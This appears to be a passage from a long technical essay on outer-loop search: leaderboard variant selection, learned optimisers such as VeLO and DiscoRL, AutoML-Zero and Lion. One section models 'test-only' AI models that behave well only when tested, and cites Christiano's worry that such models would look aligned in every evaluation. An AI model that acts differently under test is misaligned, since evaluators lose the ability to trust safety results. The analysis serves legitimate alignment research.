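*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that population-based training, by choosing on current scores, favours whatever helps soonest and can end up with worse networks. Good hand-tuned schedules, it notes, often keep the learning rate high for much of the run. An early drop in the learning rate may then be selected for the same kind of reason as the wide, shallow cells in architecture search, which is that it did well at the time the outer loop measured it.

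### Private variants on a public leaderboard

After training, a developer often has several finished versions, each better at different tasks, and has to pick one. The website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, can influence this choice. Visitors enter a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. A 38-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-scoring model about 55% of the time.

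Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many unreleased versions there and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Counting the leaderboard for image tasks, Meta had 43. Keeping the best of 27 adds at most 4.8 selection bits. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.)

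To measure the effect of such a choice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena disputes much of this. It says the uncertainty ranges of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. It also objects to the paper's simulation because the researchers chose the spread of scores themselves. The simulation is hard to rely on anyway, because the paper gives its effect as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in.

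The identical copies provide a separate check, because their scores have uncertainty ranges of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% ranges, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. This is compatible with Arena's smaller figure, because scores based on more votes have less error. Selection can therefore inflate an early score noticeably, but the 100-point figure looks much too high for luck alone.

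Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about private testing. Arena disputes this, saying that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows several private variants per developer and treats a released model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes.

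New votes correct the score but do not change which model the developer released. Arena considers this a benefit because testing helps developers find their best models. That is right if the variants differ in real quality and the voters' preferences match what the developer wants. Otherwise, the selected model may have features whose only explanation is that they appealed to Arena's voters.

Testing can also influence a model by supplying training data. When Singh and colleagues increased their variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's further training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model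 as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Still, thousands of prompts can give a model far more information than a choice among 27 variants can.

### Selecting on safety tests

A model may pass a safety test because it behaves well in general, or because it behaves well whenever it appears to be under test. Better measurement alone does not solve this problem, because no score can distinguish the two cases if they produce the same results, as with the tampered camera in Christiano's example.

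The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer's methods would produce 1,000 candidate models of three kinds:

- 700 are sound, and pass a safety test 80% of the time. They sometimes fail through honest mistakes.
- 250 are faulty, and pass 20% of the time.
- 50 are "test-only" models, which behave well only under test and always pass.

The developer discards every model that fails and releases one of the rest at random. If the results of repeated tests are independent, the expected numbers are:

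| Tests passed | Sound | Faulty | Test-only | Chance that the released model is sound | Chance that it is test-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 250 | 50 | 70% | 5% |
| 1 | 560 | 50 | 50 | 85% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 448 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 75 | 0 | 50 | 60% | 40% |

The first row is the prior, and the later rows follow from Bayes' rule. The first one or two tests help a lot because they remove most of the faulty models. Further tests mainly remove sound models that make mistakes, so the chance of releasing a test-only model keeps rising. A test that sound models always passed would prevent that rise, but it would still leave one test-only model for every 14 sound ones. To improve on that ratio, the developer needs evidence that distinguishes the two kinds, such as an explanation of why each model passes.

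Discarding failures at least leaves the remaining models unchanged. If the developer instead trained the 250 faulty models until they passed, gradient descent might make them all sound, bringing the share of sound candidates to 95%. It might also make them all test-only, bringing the test-only share to 30%, and the test scores would be the same in both cases. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano worries about the second outcome. He expects that if developers train models in environments that penalise bad behaviour, or keep adjusting their methods until the scores there improve, the models may just get better at avoiding the penalty. He adds that a model that aimed to be deployed as widely as possible would try to look aligned in every evaluation.

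After some models fail a test, researchers may change the data or the reward and train again. This falls somewhere between discarding the failed models and training directly on the test, because the test results influence what the next models learn. How much influence they have depends on how closely the changes target the test, and researchers often don't record such decisions.

These choices carry little information. Even if a developer made 1,000 separate decisions, each among ten options, they would add at most about 3,300 selection bits. A model with a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each holds 16 billion bits. Many of those may be left over from the random initialisation, but if only one in 10,000 recorded learned structure, gradient descent would still have written 1.6 million bits. The details of any elaborate mechanism for recognising tests therefore almost certainly come from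 the inner loop, as with picking the best of many seeds.

A few bits of selection can still decide which mechanism reaches users. In the invented example, about one candidate in eight passes all ten tests, so the tests add about three bits of selection and make a test-only model eight times as likely. A choice made before training can have a wider effect. Whether to include code in the training data is a one-bit decision, but it changes the values that gradient descent gives to nearly every parameter.

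## Learned optimisers and learned reinforcement-learning rules

In the searches over networks described so far, people still wrote the optimiser, the rule in the inner loop that turns a gradient into a change in the parameters. In plain gradient descent, the learning rate is the only number in this rule that the outer loop can change. Meta-learning trains a learning procedure on many problems so that it learns new ones better. It can replace the whole rule with a neural network, so that the outer loop produces a network that trains other networks.

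The outer loop can contribute more when it trains the optimiser itself. Searches over architectures and settings could add a few thousand selection bits at most, but a network that serves as an optimiser may have a million parameters, and the outer loop sets all of them.

### The two-level objective

Let θ_t be the parameters of the network in training after t steps, g_t the gradient of its error, and η the parameters of the update rule U. One step of the inner loop is

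θ_(t+1) = θ_t − U(g_t, …; η)

The dots stand for anything else the rule may read, such as the current error or a running average of past gradients. The outer loop looks for the η that minimises

L(η) = the average over many tasks of ℓ(θ_N(η))

where N is the number of steps in a run and ℓ is the network's error at the end of it. The final parameters θ_N depend on η because every step on the way went through U. In plain gradient descent η is just the learning rate, so an ordinary learning-rate sweep is the same problem with one unknown, and a developer can solve it by trying 20 values. With a million unknowns that is hopeless, and the outer loop needs a gradient of its own.

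One way to compute the gradient with respect to η is to apply the chain rule backwards through the entire training run. This takes a lot of memory. It is also often unstable, because a tiny change in η affects every later step. If each step enlarges a small difference by 1%, 2,000 steps enlarge it by a factor of more than 400 million.

Evolution strategies avoid this by treating the run as a black box. The outer loop draws a random vector ε, trains one network with the rule η + σε and another with η − σε, where σ is a small number, and compares the final errors. A common form of the estimate is

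[L(η + σε) − L(η − σε)] / 2σ × ε

averaged over many random vectors. If the network trained with η + σε ends with the lower error, the bracket is negative, and stepping against the gradient moves η in the direction of ε. The result is the slope of L after smoothing over changes of about size σ, which averages out the abrupt jumps.

Each estimate needs complete training runs, so researchers often use persistent evolution strategies, a variant that needs less computation. It updates η partway through a run and keeps track of earlier random changes so that their delayed effects still count. *GradMetaNet* (2025) used it with 16 parallel runs and 50,000 updates, one every 50 steps, for a total of about 40 million inner steps. The paper compared the result with Adam, the usual hand-designed optimiser, which scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. Tuning Adam took 20 runs.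 On an image task with 2,000 steps per run, that is 40,000 steps, about a thousandth of the number used to train the learned optimiser.

### VeLO

The largest search of this kind up to 2022, reported in *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), took about 4,000 TPU-months. It ran at Google for four weeks, on 1,000 to 4,000 chips at a time. According to a later evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), meta-training also included a search over its own hyperparameters, spread over four phases.

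VeLO has two levels. For each block of weights in the network it trains, such as all the weights between two layers, it runs an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a memory from step to step. The LSTM has 512 units and four sets of internal connections, so it has at least 4 × 512², or just over a million, parameters. It takes in summaries of the block's weights and gradients, the current training error and the fraction of the run completed, and it outputs all the weights of a second, tiny network with two hidden layers of four units each. The tiny network runs separately on every parameter in the block and produces the change to that parameter. This design saves computation because the LSTM runs only once per block. The LSTMs for different blocks also exchange a shared signal.

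Metz and colleagues generated the training tasks at random, varying the kind of network, the dataset, the error function, the width, the depth and the activation function. The networks included image classifiers, transformers, autoencoders and other learned optimisers. Each estimate of the outer gradient required training networks to completion, and each outer update combined the results of 10,000 to 40,000 tasks. The outer loop judged a run only by its final training error, which explains why the error sometimes levels off or even rises in the middle of a run with VeLO.

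They then tested VeLO on 83 small tasks they had designed by hand. On every task, VeLO without any tuning beat all the hand-designed optimisers whose learning rates they had tuned. Adam needed more than four times as many steps as VeLO to reach the same error on about half the tasks, and more than 16 times as many on 14% of them. They also tried 1,000 combinations of settings per task for a version of Adam, and VeLO still beat it on over 85% of the tasks.

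VeLO did much worse outside the range of its meta-training, which contained few networks with even 25 million parameters. It fell behind on networks with more than about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimiser that used a quarter as much data per step. Its longest meta-training runs had 200,000 steps, and its performance declined as test runs approached and passed that length. Users have to give VeLO the number of steps in advance. If they later extend the run, the error tends to drift upwards, and if they reset VeLO's memory first, the error jumps. Metz and colleagues also used VeLO to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, but with one of two training methods, the robot only learned to stand still.

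Later learned optimisers need far less meta-training. *Celo2* (2026) reports better results than VeLO on large tasks, including a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and good performance on unfamiliar tasks after only a few GPU-hours of meta-training. The optimiser in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) was meta-trained on only 160 steps of a run but could train language models for 100,000 steps. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) moved computation from short runs to longer ones where the optimiser was failing, and needed less than 7 hours on an H100 chip. They still say that learned optimisers often cannot compete with Adam and Muon, a newer hand-designed method.

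VeLO used 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million TPU-hours. The chips differ, but the drop to a few hours is large enough that anyone with the code and seeds could now repeat the whole search in a day.

### Explaining four optimisers from their structure

Can anyone explain a learned optimiser by examining the finished product? Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, tried this with four small ones. Each was a recurrent network that ran separately on every parameter and received nothing but that parameter's gradient. The outer loop had trained each on one kind of task to minimise the average error over a run:

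- linear regression, with randomly generated problems;
- the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with two variables and a curved valley that leads to the minimum;
- "two moons", in which a network with 8,577 parameters learns to separate two crescents of points;
- MNIST, in which a network with 82,250 parameters learns to recognise handwritten digits.

For comparison, the researchers tuned three hand-designed optimisers on each task, choosing from 2,500 combinations of settings. The learned optimisers beat all three on the measure used in meta-training, so their better performance needed an explanation.

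The analysis treats an optimiser as a dynamical system, meaning a set of numbers that changes from step to step by a fixed rule. Let h be the optimiser's memory. At step k,

h_(k+1) = F(h_k, g_k)

and the parameter changes by w · h_(k+1), a weighted sum of the numbers in memory. The outer loop has set both F and the weights w. F is too complicated to read directly, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the memory still and plotted the parameter's change against the gradient. Familiar methods have recognisable plots. Gradient descent gives a straight line whose steepness is the learning rate. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the line at both ends. Momentum, which keeps part of the previous movement, shifts the line up or down, while RMSProp, a relative of Adam, changes its steepness.

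They also looked for fixed points, which are memory states h* that satisfy h* = F(h*, g*), so that the memory would stay there for as long as the gradient stayed at g*. Close to a fixed point F is almost linear, and the memory's movement separates into independent directions. Along direction j, the memory v_j follows

new v_j = β_j v_j + α_j g + constant

where β_j comes from an eigenvalue of F's matrix of derivatives. This is the formula for momentum. With β_j = 0.9, for example, a gradient loses about half of its influence in seven steps.

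The Rosenbrock optimiser's memory always settled at a single fixed point, where one direction dominated. Moving the memory along that direction shifted the plotted line, as momentum does. Some learned optimisers had a β that exactly matched the best hand-tuned momentum setting, and performed exactly as well as momentum.

All four also flattened the line for large gradients, which is a soft form of clipping. This mattered less in linear regression, where nearly all the gradients fell on the straight part of the line, than on the Rosenbrock function, which produced some gradients large enough to reach the flat part.

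The optimisers for linear regression and MNIST had learning-rate schedules. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues supplied no gradient, the memory still moved from its starting state to the fixed point, and the line's steepness changed on the way. This movement cancels out in the weighted sum w · h, so it changes the learning rate without moving the parameter.

Like RMSProp, the optimisers also reduced the learning rate when gradients were large, but they did so through a new mechanism. Each constant gradient has a different fixed point, and these points lie along an S-shaped curve. A run of large gradients pulls the memory towards one end of the curve, where the plotted line is shallower, so the steps are smaller. When the gradients shrink, the memory returns to the middle.

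The MNIST optimiser used different learning rates in different layers, and lower ones for biases (constants added to a unit's input) than for weights. It may have distinguished these parameters by the size of their gradients, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this finding is only a correlation.

This is good evidence that the product of an outer loop can be explained mechanistically without the search history. Explaining momentum required the finished optimiser and some typical gradients, but no record of the candidates that meta-training had rejected. The history does explain why the Rosenbrock optimiser depends more on clipping than the linear-regression one, because the Rosenbrock optimiser was trained on problems with occasional very large gradients.

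Maheswaranathan and colleagues say, however, that they lack a "holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together. They suggest trying to distil the mechanisms into a simpler optimiser, which would be a stronger test of the explanation. If a short hand-written rule performed as well as the learned one, there would be little left to explain. Most of the behaviour they found was already in textbooks, which made it easier to recognise than an unfamiliar principle would have been.

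VeLO is much harder to explain than these four because it reads many more quantities, rewrites its tiny networks at every step and passes signals between blocks. Metz and colleagues mainly studied its behaviour. They found that VeLO starts with small steps, enlarges them and then shrinks them again, though nobody had built in such a schedule. Its step sizes could also differ by a factor of up to a million between blocks of the same network, which none of the hand-designed optimisers they examined produced. How VeLO produces this behaviour has not yet been explained, but nothing in these observations suggests that it has no efficient explanation.

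### DiscoRL

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) receives rewards but no correct answers. Its update rule therefore has to work out which earlier actions deserve credit. Most hand-designed rules make the agent predict its future reward and then use those predictions to judge its actions. In 2020, Junhyuk Oh and several colleagues presented an outer loop that also finds out what the agent should predict, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. DiscoRL is a much larger version from Google DeepMind, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The project page by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), *disco rl*, describes the method, which works roughly like this:

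1. Create a population of agents, each with its own environment. An agent outputs a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and a long list of predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
2. Feed the agents' outputs and rewards into a shared neural network, the meta-network. It returns targets for the policy and the predictions.
3. Adjust each agent's parameters so that its outputs move closer to the targets.
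4. Measure how well the updated agents do, and calculate backwards through their updates to find how the meta-network should change.
5. Repeat, replacing old agents with new ones.

The meta-network starts with random parameters, so the first targets are meaningless. At the end, researchers freeze it and use it to train new agents from scratch. The step that adjusts it follows the chain rule:

slope of J with respect to η ≈ average of (effect of η on θ) × (effect of θ on J)

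where η is the meta-network's parameters, θ an agent's, and J the reward that the agent collects.

The finished rule has two versions. The figures below come from a blogger's reading notes on the *Nature* paper, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026).

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments in the outer loop | 57 Atari games | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 |
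| Agents in the population | 128 | 206 |
| Computation | 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | 13.86, above all earlier published rules | similar |
| Crafter, a survival game | competitive | human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | third on the 2021 challenge leaderboard | higher score |

The Atari figure is an average over the middle half of results. By the benchmark's usual convention, 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Neither version was meta-trained on Crafter or NetHack, so meta-training had produced something more general than a way to train agents for particular games.

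Like VeLO, Disco103 can do badly under unfamiliar conditions. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used it to train small agents on six tasks for 4 million steps each, whereas agents in DiscoRL's meta-training ran for at least 20 million. DQN, a hand-designed rule from 2015, did better on four of the tasks. One was the Atari game Breakout, where the agents read the game's memory instead of the screen. Disco103's agents averaged 1.6 points and DQN's averaged 9.2.

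Oh and colleagues also found that Disco57's predictions often spike before large rewards and carry information about how random the agent's choice of actions will be later. According to the reading notes, the predictions also respond to different parts of the screen from those that affect the policy or ordinary reward predictions. Changing the agent's later predictions strongly changes the current targets, so the rule, like many hand-designed ones, uses bootstrapping, in which an agent learns from its own later predictions.

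This explains some of what the predictions contain and shows that the rule uses them. It does not explain what each prediction means or reduce the meta-network to a formula. It also covers only Disco57. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, points out that this left unexplained Disco103's long-term memory, which the meta-network carries from one update to the next throughout an agent's training.

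Luo tested the memory by interfering with it during Catch, a simple game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. With the memory intact, agents learned well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When he reset the memory to zero after every update, they learned well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. He also took the memory from a run with huge rewards and gave it to new agents with tiny rewards. These agents scored 0.53 if the memory could then change, but 0.02 if he kept restoring the transplanted version. The memory evidently helps the rule cope with small rewards, at least in this game, but these experiments don't show how.

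Another of Luo's experiments shows how easy it is to credit a rule with the wrong property. After he reversed the controls midway through training, Disco103's agents seemed to recover much better than DQN's. But DQN was learning from a larger store of old experience, and once he made the stores equal, DQN did slightly better.

In a 2022 case that Luo cites, researchers analysed one learned function within a reinforcement-learning algorithm and derived a new closed-form rule from it. The outer loop can also search for rules in the form of readable code. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with neural networks.

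### Whether the rule belongs in the network's explanation

If an image classifier was trained with VeLO, which nobody has explained, does an explanation of the classifier have to include VeLO?

The counterargument is that a trained classifier's weights determine its output for every input, and VeLO does not run when the classifier does. If VeLO and Adam produced the same weights, the two classifiers would behave identically, and any mechanistic explanation of one would apply to the other. For example, Maheswaranathan and colleagues explained momentum in the four small optimisers without explaining the method that had trained them.

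The argument for counting learned update rules as a source of unexplained structure is that the rule affects which weights training reaches. Suppose a network has only two weights, its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it is trained on a single example with inputs 2 and 1 and correct output 5. Many pairs of weights fit this example perfectly. If both weights start at zero, the update rule determines which pair training finds.

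| Update rule | Final weights | Output for the new inputs 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| Equal steps for both weights | 1.67 and 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Learning rate a million times higher for w₁ | 2.5 and almost 0 | almost 0 |

The last rule is artificial, but the factor of a million matches the largest difference in step size that Metz and colleagues found within a network trained by VeLO. All three networks have zero training error but give different answers on the new inputs. The weights alone are enough to calculate each network's answer, but explaining why the last network ignores its second input, when an equally good fit would use it, requires knowing the rule that trained it.

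A learned rule can also carry information from other tasks. Metz and colleagues note that the outer loop can score a rule by the trained network's error on held-out data, which favours rules whose networks generalise well. In the example, if the two inputs had mattered equally in most earlier tasks, such an outer loop would tend to choose equal steps. The network would then have a preference that came from neither its own data nor its random seed. The size of the rule limits how much information the outer loop can contribute. The learning-rate formula of Li, Zheng and colleagues takes about 50 bits to write down, but a rule with a million 32-bit parameters could hold 32 million bits. Much of that is probably left over from random starting values, but the bit count of such a rule is too large to guarantee that the outer loop's contribution is small.

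Experiments show that learned rules produce distinctive behaviour, but not that the resulting networks are harder to explain. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-designed rule for agents that learn together. Disco103's distinctive response to changing partners persisted when the researchers used wider networks, gave MAPPO different information and tuned the settings of both rules in 432 runs. They conclude that the response is intrinsic to the rule. However, the rule alone does not determine the result. Gaspard trained his own rule on randomly generated environments and used it to train five agents on Space Invaders. Three scored between 271 and 284, and the other two scored 19 and 34. Because all five agents were trained with the same rule, even a complete explanation of it would not be enough to explain the difference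 in their scores.

The case against is stronger for a network that has finished training. An unexplained rule leaves a gap in the explanation of how the network developed, but the network's mechanism can still be found in its weights. The rule becomes part of the mechanism only if it keeps running. An agent that continues to learn with Disco103 after deployment will change in ways that depend on the meta-network and its memory, so nobody can explain its future behaviour from its current weights alone.

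DiscoRL's agents also contain parts that are hard to explain without knowing the rule. A finished agent chooses actions from its policy, but it still produces the long list of predictions, which only the meta-network used. The layers that compute the policy also help compute the predictions, so they may contain features that do not affect any action. Someone who studied only the agent could find that a feature responds before large rewards and still not know why it was there.

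History also matters for fixing a problem or anticipating it in the next network. When Metz and colleagues trained language models with 100 million parameters, many runs failed because the internal values grew without limit until they caused numerical precision errors. This fully explains the mechanism of the failure. The values probably grew because these runs were much larger than any in VeLO's meta-training, and the remedy was to add a small constant pull towards zero on every weight during training.

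An unexplained rule could still make the mechanism harder to find. Nobody can rule out that it hides structure in the weights in the way Winer worries about, although there is no evidence that VeLO or DiscoRL does. Each of the 83 test tasks trains in under an hour on one chip, so an ARC-style explainer with the same budget as the run it monitors would have less than an hour to explain updates from a rule that took 2.9 million chip-hours to find. The explainer would need an explanation of VeLO built in beforehand, but somebody would have to produce that only once for all the networks VeLO trains.

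## Training algorithms written by evolutionary search and by language models

VeLO stores its update rule in the weights of a neural network, and nobody has yet reduced it to a formula. Other outer loops search for a learning rule written as a short computer program. People can read such a program, delete a line and see whether it still works, so it should be much easier to explain.

### Starting from empty programs

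*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested how much of machine learning a search could discover with very little help. It searched over programs with three parts. Setup prepares a small memory, Predict produces an answer for each example, and Learn is given the correct answer and changes the memory. The programs can use 65 operations from school mathematics, such as adding vectors or taking a sine. Derivatives are not among them, so a program that learns by gradient descent has to build the gradient from simpler steps. In the main experiments, all three parts started empty. The search method was regularised evolution, which also produced AmoebaNet, and its mutations insert, delete or alter instructions.

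Good programs are rare in this space. For linear regression, one of the simplest learning problems, only about one random program in 10 million did as well as a hand-written solution, even with the program's length fixed and all unnecessary operations removed. Evolution succeeded five times as often. On harder problems random search found nothing, whereas almost any random architecture in the DARTS space works well. The test problems were small enough for one processor core to evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. The largest experiments used 10,000 processes, and runs lasted five days. At the slower rate, that would be nearly 10^13 programs, many of them duplicates.

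In one experiment, Real and colleagues used a neural network with random weights to supply the correct answers, and allowed the search only the operations that a two-layer network needs. When the search scored programs on a single network, the best program contained that network's weights. When it scored them on many networks with different weights, such as 100, memorising weights no longer helped, and the best program contained working code for backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients. A search with 58 operations available for predicting and learning found a program that could tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a tuned two-layer network.

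The evolved code took some effort to interpret. Software first removed the instructions that had no effect. Real and colleagues then looked for fragments that recurred in independent searches, deleted them to see whether accuracy fell, and inserted the useful ones into simpler programs to see whether they helped there too. In the best program, only four of the six fragments that looked interesting made a clear difference. The most important added up the weights from every training step and used the total for predictions. Removing it lowered accuracy by 4.11%, while removing the random noise that the program added to its inputs lowered it by 0.16%.

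Repeating the search also showed which conditions produced which features:

| Change to the search tasks | Feature that evolved | Searches with the feature | Control searches with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Random noise inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes through the data instead of 100 | A learning rate that shrinks over time | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
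| Ten classes instead of two | A learning rate calculated from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The first two features are standard techniques for those conditions. The experiment gives strong evidence that tasks with ten classes cause the third to evolve, but Real and colleagues say they do not know why. A record of one search could not have established this cause, because it would not show what happens with two classes.

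Some features had no deeper reason behind them. For example, certain programs used the length of a particular vector as the learning rate because it happened to work well on the small tasks used in the search. On larger data, accuracy could drop dramatically. Real and colleagues fixed this by replacing the expression with a tunable constant. Someone who read only the code might have spent a long time looking for a principle that connected the vector to the learning rate.

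### From evolved code to Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used a similar search to improve only the optimiser. They started from AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Each search ran on 100 TPU chips for about 72 hours and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Many were equivalent to earlier ones, so the search only had to test 20,000 to 30,000 of them. The whole project used about 3,000 TPU-days.

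The program that became Lion had 21 lines of calculation. Eight had no effect on the output, including one that subtracted a variable from itself. By the end of these searches, useless lines made up about 70% of a typical program. Chen and colleagues kept them during the search because each mutation changes only one line, and a useless line can be a step towards a larger change.

Software removed the eight lines, and people simplified the rest. Here g is the gradient, and m and v are the program's two memory variables.

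| Step in the evolved program | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Limit the length of g, then take the arcsine of each entry | Removed, with no drop in quality |
| m = 0.1g + 0.9v | Kept |
| Square m, take the square root and divide m by the result | Became the sign of m, which is the same thing |
| v = 1.109m − 0.109g | Merged with the line for m into one running average |
| m = cosh(update) | Removed, because the next step overwrites m |
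| Add 0.46 times the weights to the update | Became weight decay with an adjustable strength |

The merged average involves a small change that is easy to miss. Substituting the second line of the table into the fourth gives

new v = 0.002g + 0.998v.

Chen and colleagues describe the combined constant as about 0.99, which is 0.9 × 1.1, and use 0.99 as Lion's default. The unrounded constants give 0.998. An average with 0.998 covers roughly the last 560 gradients, compared with about 100 for 0.99. The published rule therefore only approximates the evolved program, even apart from the steps that people removed.

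If θ is the parameters, η the learning rate, λ the strength of the weight decay and m the one remaining memory variable, Lion's update is

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

θ ← θ − η(sign(c) + λθ)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 by default. The sign is +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay, every parameter moves by the same amount at each step. A gradient of 100 has no more effect on the size of the step than a gradient of 0.001. Lion also stores one number per parameter, where AdamW stores two.

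Lion raised the accuracy of one image classifier on ImageNet from 75.48% to 77.44%. For language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion word-pieces, it did not change the prediction error but slightly improved average scores on other tasks. Chen and colleagues report that its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant on some large datasets and was smaller with small batches.

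The search could easily have returned a worse algorithm, because programs often kept improving on the small search tasks while getting worse on tasks about 500 times larger. In half of 50 searches, this decline started early. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks, then chose Lion for its simplicity and low memory use as well as its scores. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, calls Lion compact and interpretable but warns that rules discovered on small tasks need especially careful testing at full scale.

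### A theory that did not need the search

Lion's developers had only an intuitive explanation of why it works. They suggested that taking the sign adds noise, which discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely. Consistent with this, the classifier above had a higher training error with Lion than with AdamW but did better on new images.

A mathematical account followed in 2024, with a family of update rules called Lion-K. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, summarise and extend it. The family replaces the sign in Lion's update with the gradient of any convex function K. With weight decay, a rule in this family does not minimise the original training error F(θ). It minimises

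F(θ) + (1/λ) K*(λθ)

where K*, the convex conjugate of K, is a second function calculated from K. For Lion, K adds up the absolute values of its inputs. Its conjugate K* is then zero as long as no input is larger than 1 in size, and infinite otherwise. So Lion minimises the training error subject to the condition that no parameter is larger than 1/λ.

Lion's update limits how large a parameter can grow. If a positive parameter is larger than 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient, weight decay lowers it by more than the learning rate η at each step, while the sign term can raise it by at most η. The parameter therefore shrinks, whatever the gradient is. With the evolved program's decay of 0.46, the limit is about 2.2.

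This explanation uses only the finished rule, not the rejected programs, the order of the mutations or the small tasks on which the search tested candidates. The theory also applies to rules that no search produced. Chen, Li and Liu use it to show that Muon, which people designed, places a similar limit on whole weight matrices. But the constraint alone cannot be the reason Lion sometimes does better than AdamW, because AdamW also solves a constrained problem of this general kind if it converges. The theory also doesn't explain Lion's particular constants, which came from the search and from the people who rounded its results.

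### How much of the algorithm the search designed

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for one part of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the loss function, which is the formula an agent tries to minimise as it learns. Starting from scratch on simple tasks, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, in which an agent moves its prediction of future reward towards the reward it has just received plus its next prediction. Starting from DQN, an existing algorithm, the search found two algorithms that also worked well on tasks outside the search. They resembled recent hand-designed methods that prevent agents from overestimating future rewards.

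Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that people will design the learning algorithms of advanced AI themselves, and that an outer loop is unlikely to produce one that nobody understands. A reader offered the work of Co-Reyes and colleagues as a counterexample, because an evolutionary search seemed to have produced temporal-difference learning from scratch.

Byrnes answered by working out what the search had contributed. Running the final algorithm also requires code that chooses the agent's actions, stores its experience and carries out gradient descent. He guesses that this code takes many thousands of lines, all of which come from human knowledge of reinforcement learning. The search supplied only the loss function, which by his calculation contains at most 104 bits. He was not surprised that the search found temporal-difference learning, because Co-Reyes and colleagues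 had designed the search space to be able to express existing algorithms.

Byrnes compares this with a trained image classifier, which can correctly identify a photograph of a tench, though most people can't tell how by reading its huge matrices. He thinks an outer loop has done most of the design only if programmers are equally baffled by the learning algorithm it returns. Finding such an algorithm would take a great many bits of information, and he doubts that outer loops can supply them, because each trial is so slow. He does expect such searches to contribute to advanced AI by tuning algorithms that people mostly designed.

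Commenters challenged Byrnes's definition of a learning algorithm. One pointed out that GPT-3 can read a 1,000-word article and answer questions about it, which looks like learning, and that nobody designed or understands the procedure it uses. If "learning algorithm" means one that people understand, it is not surprising that people invented all of them. Another expected training to determine the large-scale organisation of future networks, much as evolution determined the layout of the brain. Byrnes thought that specifying such a layout might take hundreds or low thousands of bits, but not millions, and suspected that part of the disagreement was about words.

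These replies do not undermine his count, because GPT-3's ability to learn from text came from gradient descent in the inner loop. They do show that a system can contain a learning procedure that nobody understands even if people wrote every line of its outer loop. AutoML-Zero is a harder test for Byrnes, since it started without any learning algorithm, but people could still analyze the code it produced. VeLO is a better counterexample. It appeared a year after his post and has at least a million parameters set by an outer loop.

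Later searches over loss functions have mostly followed the pattern he described. For example, the search in *Evolving Pareto-Optimal Actor-Critic Algorithms for Generalizability and Stability* (2022) starts from SAC and other known algorithms and changes only their loss functions.

### Language models as proposers

Evolutionary searches waste most of their effort on random mutations that break the program or do nothing. A language model can suggest changes that are more likely to help. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works roughly like this:

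1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any new version.
2. The system picks a program from a database of earlier attempts and puts it in a prompt, along with other attempts and their scores.
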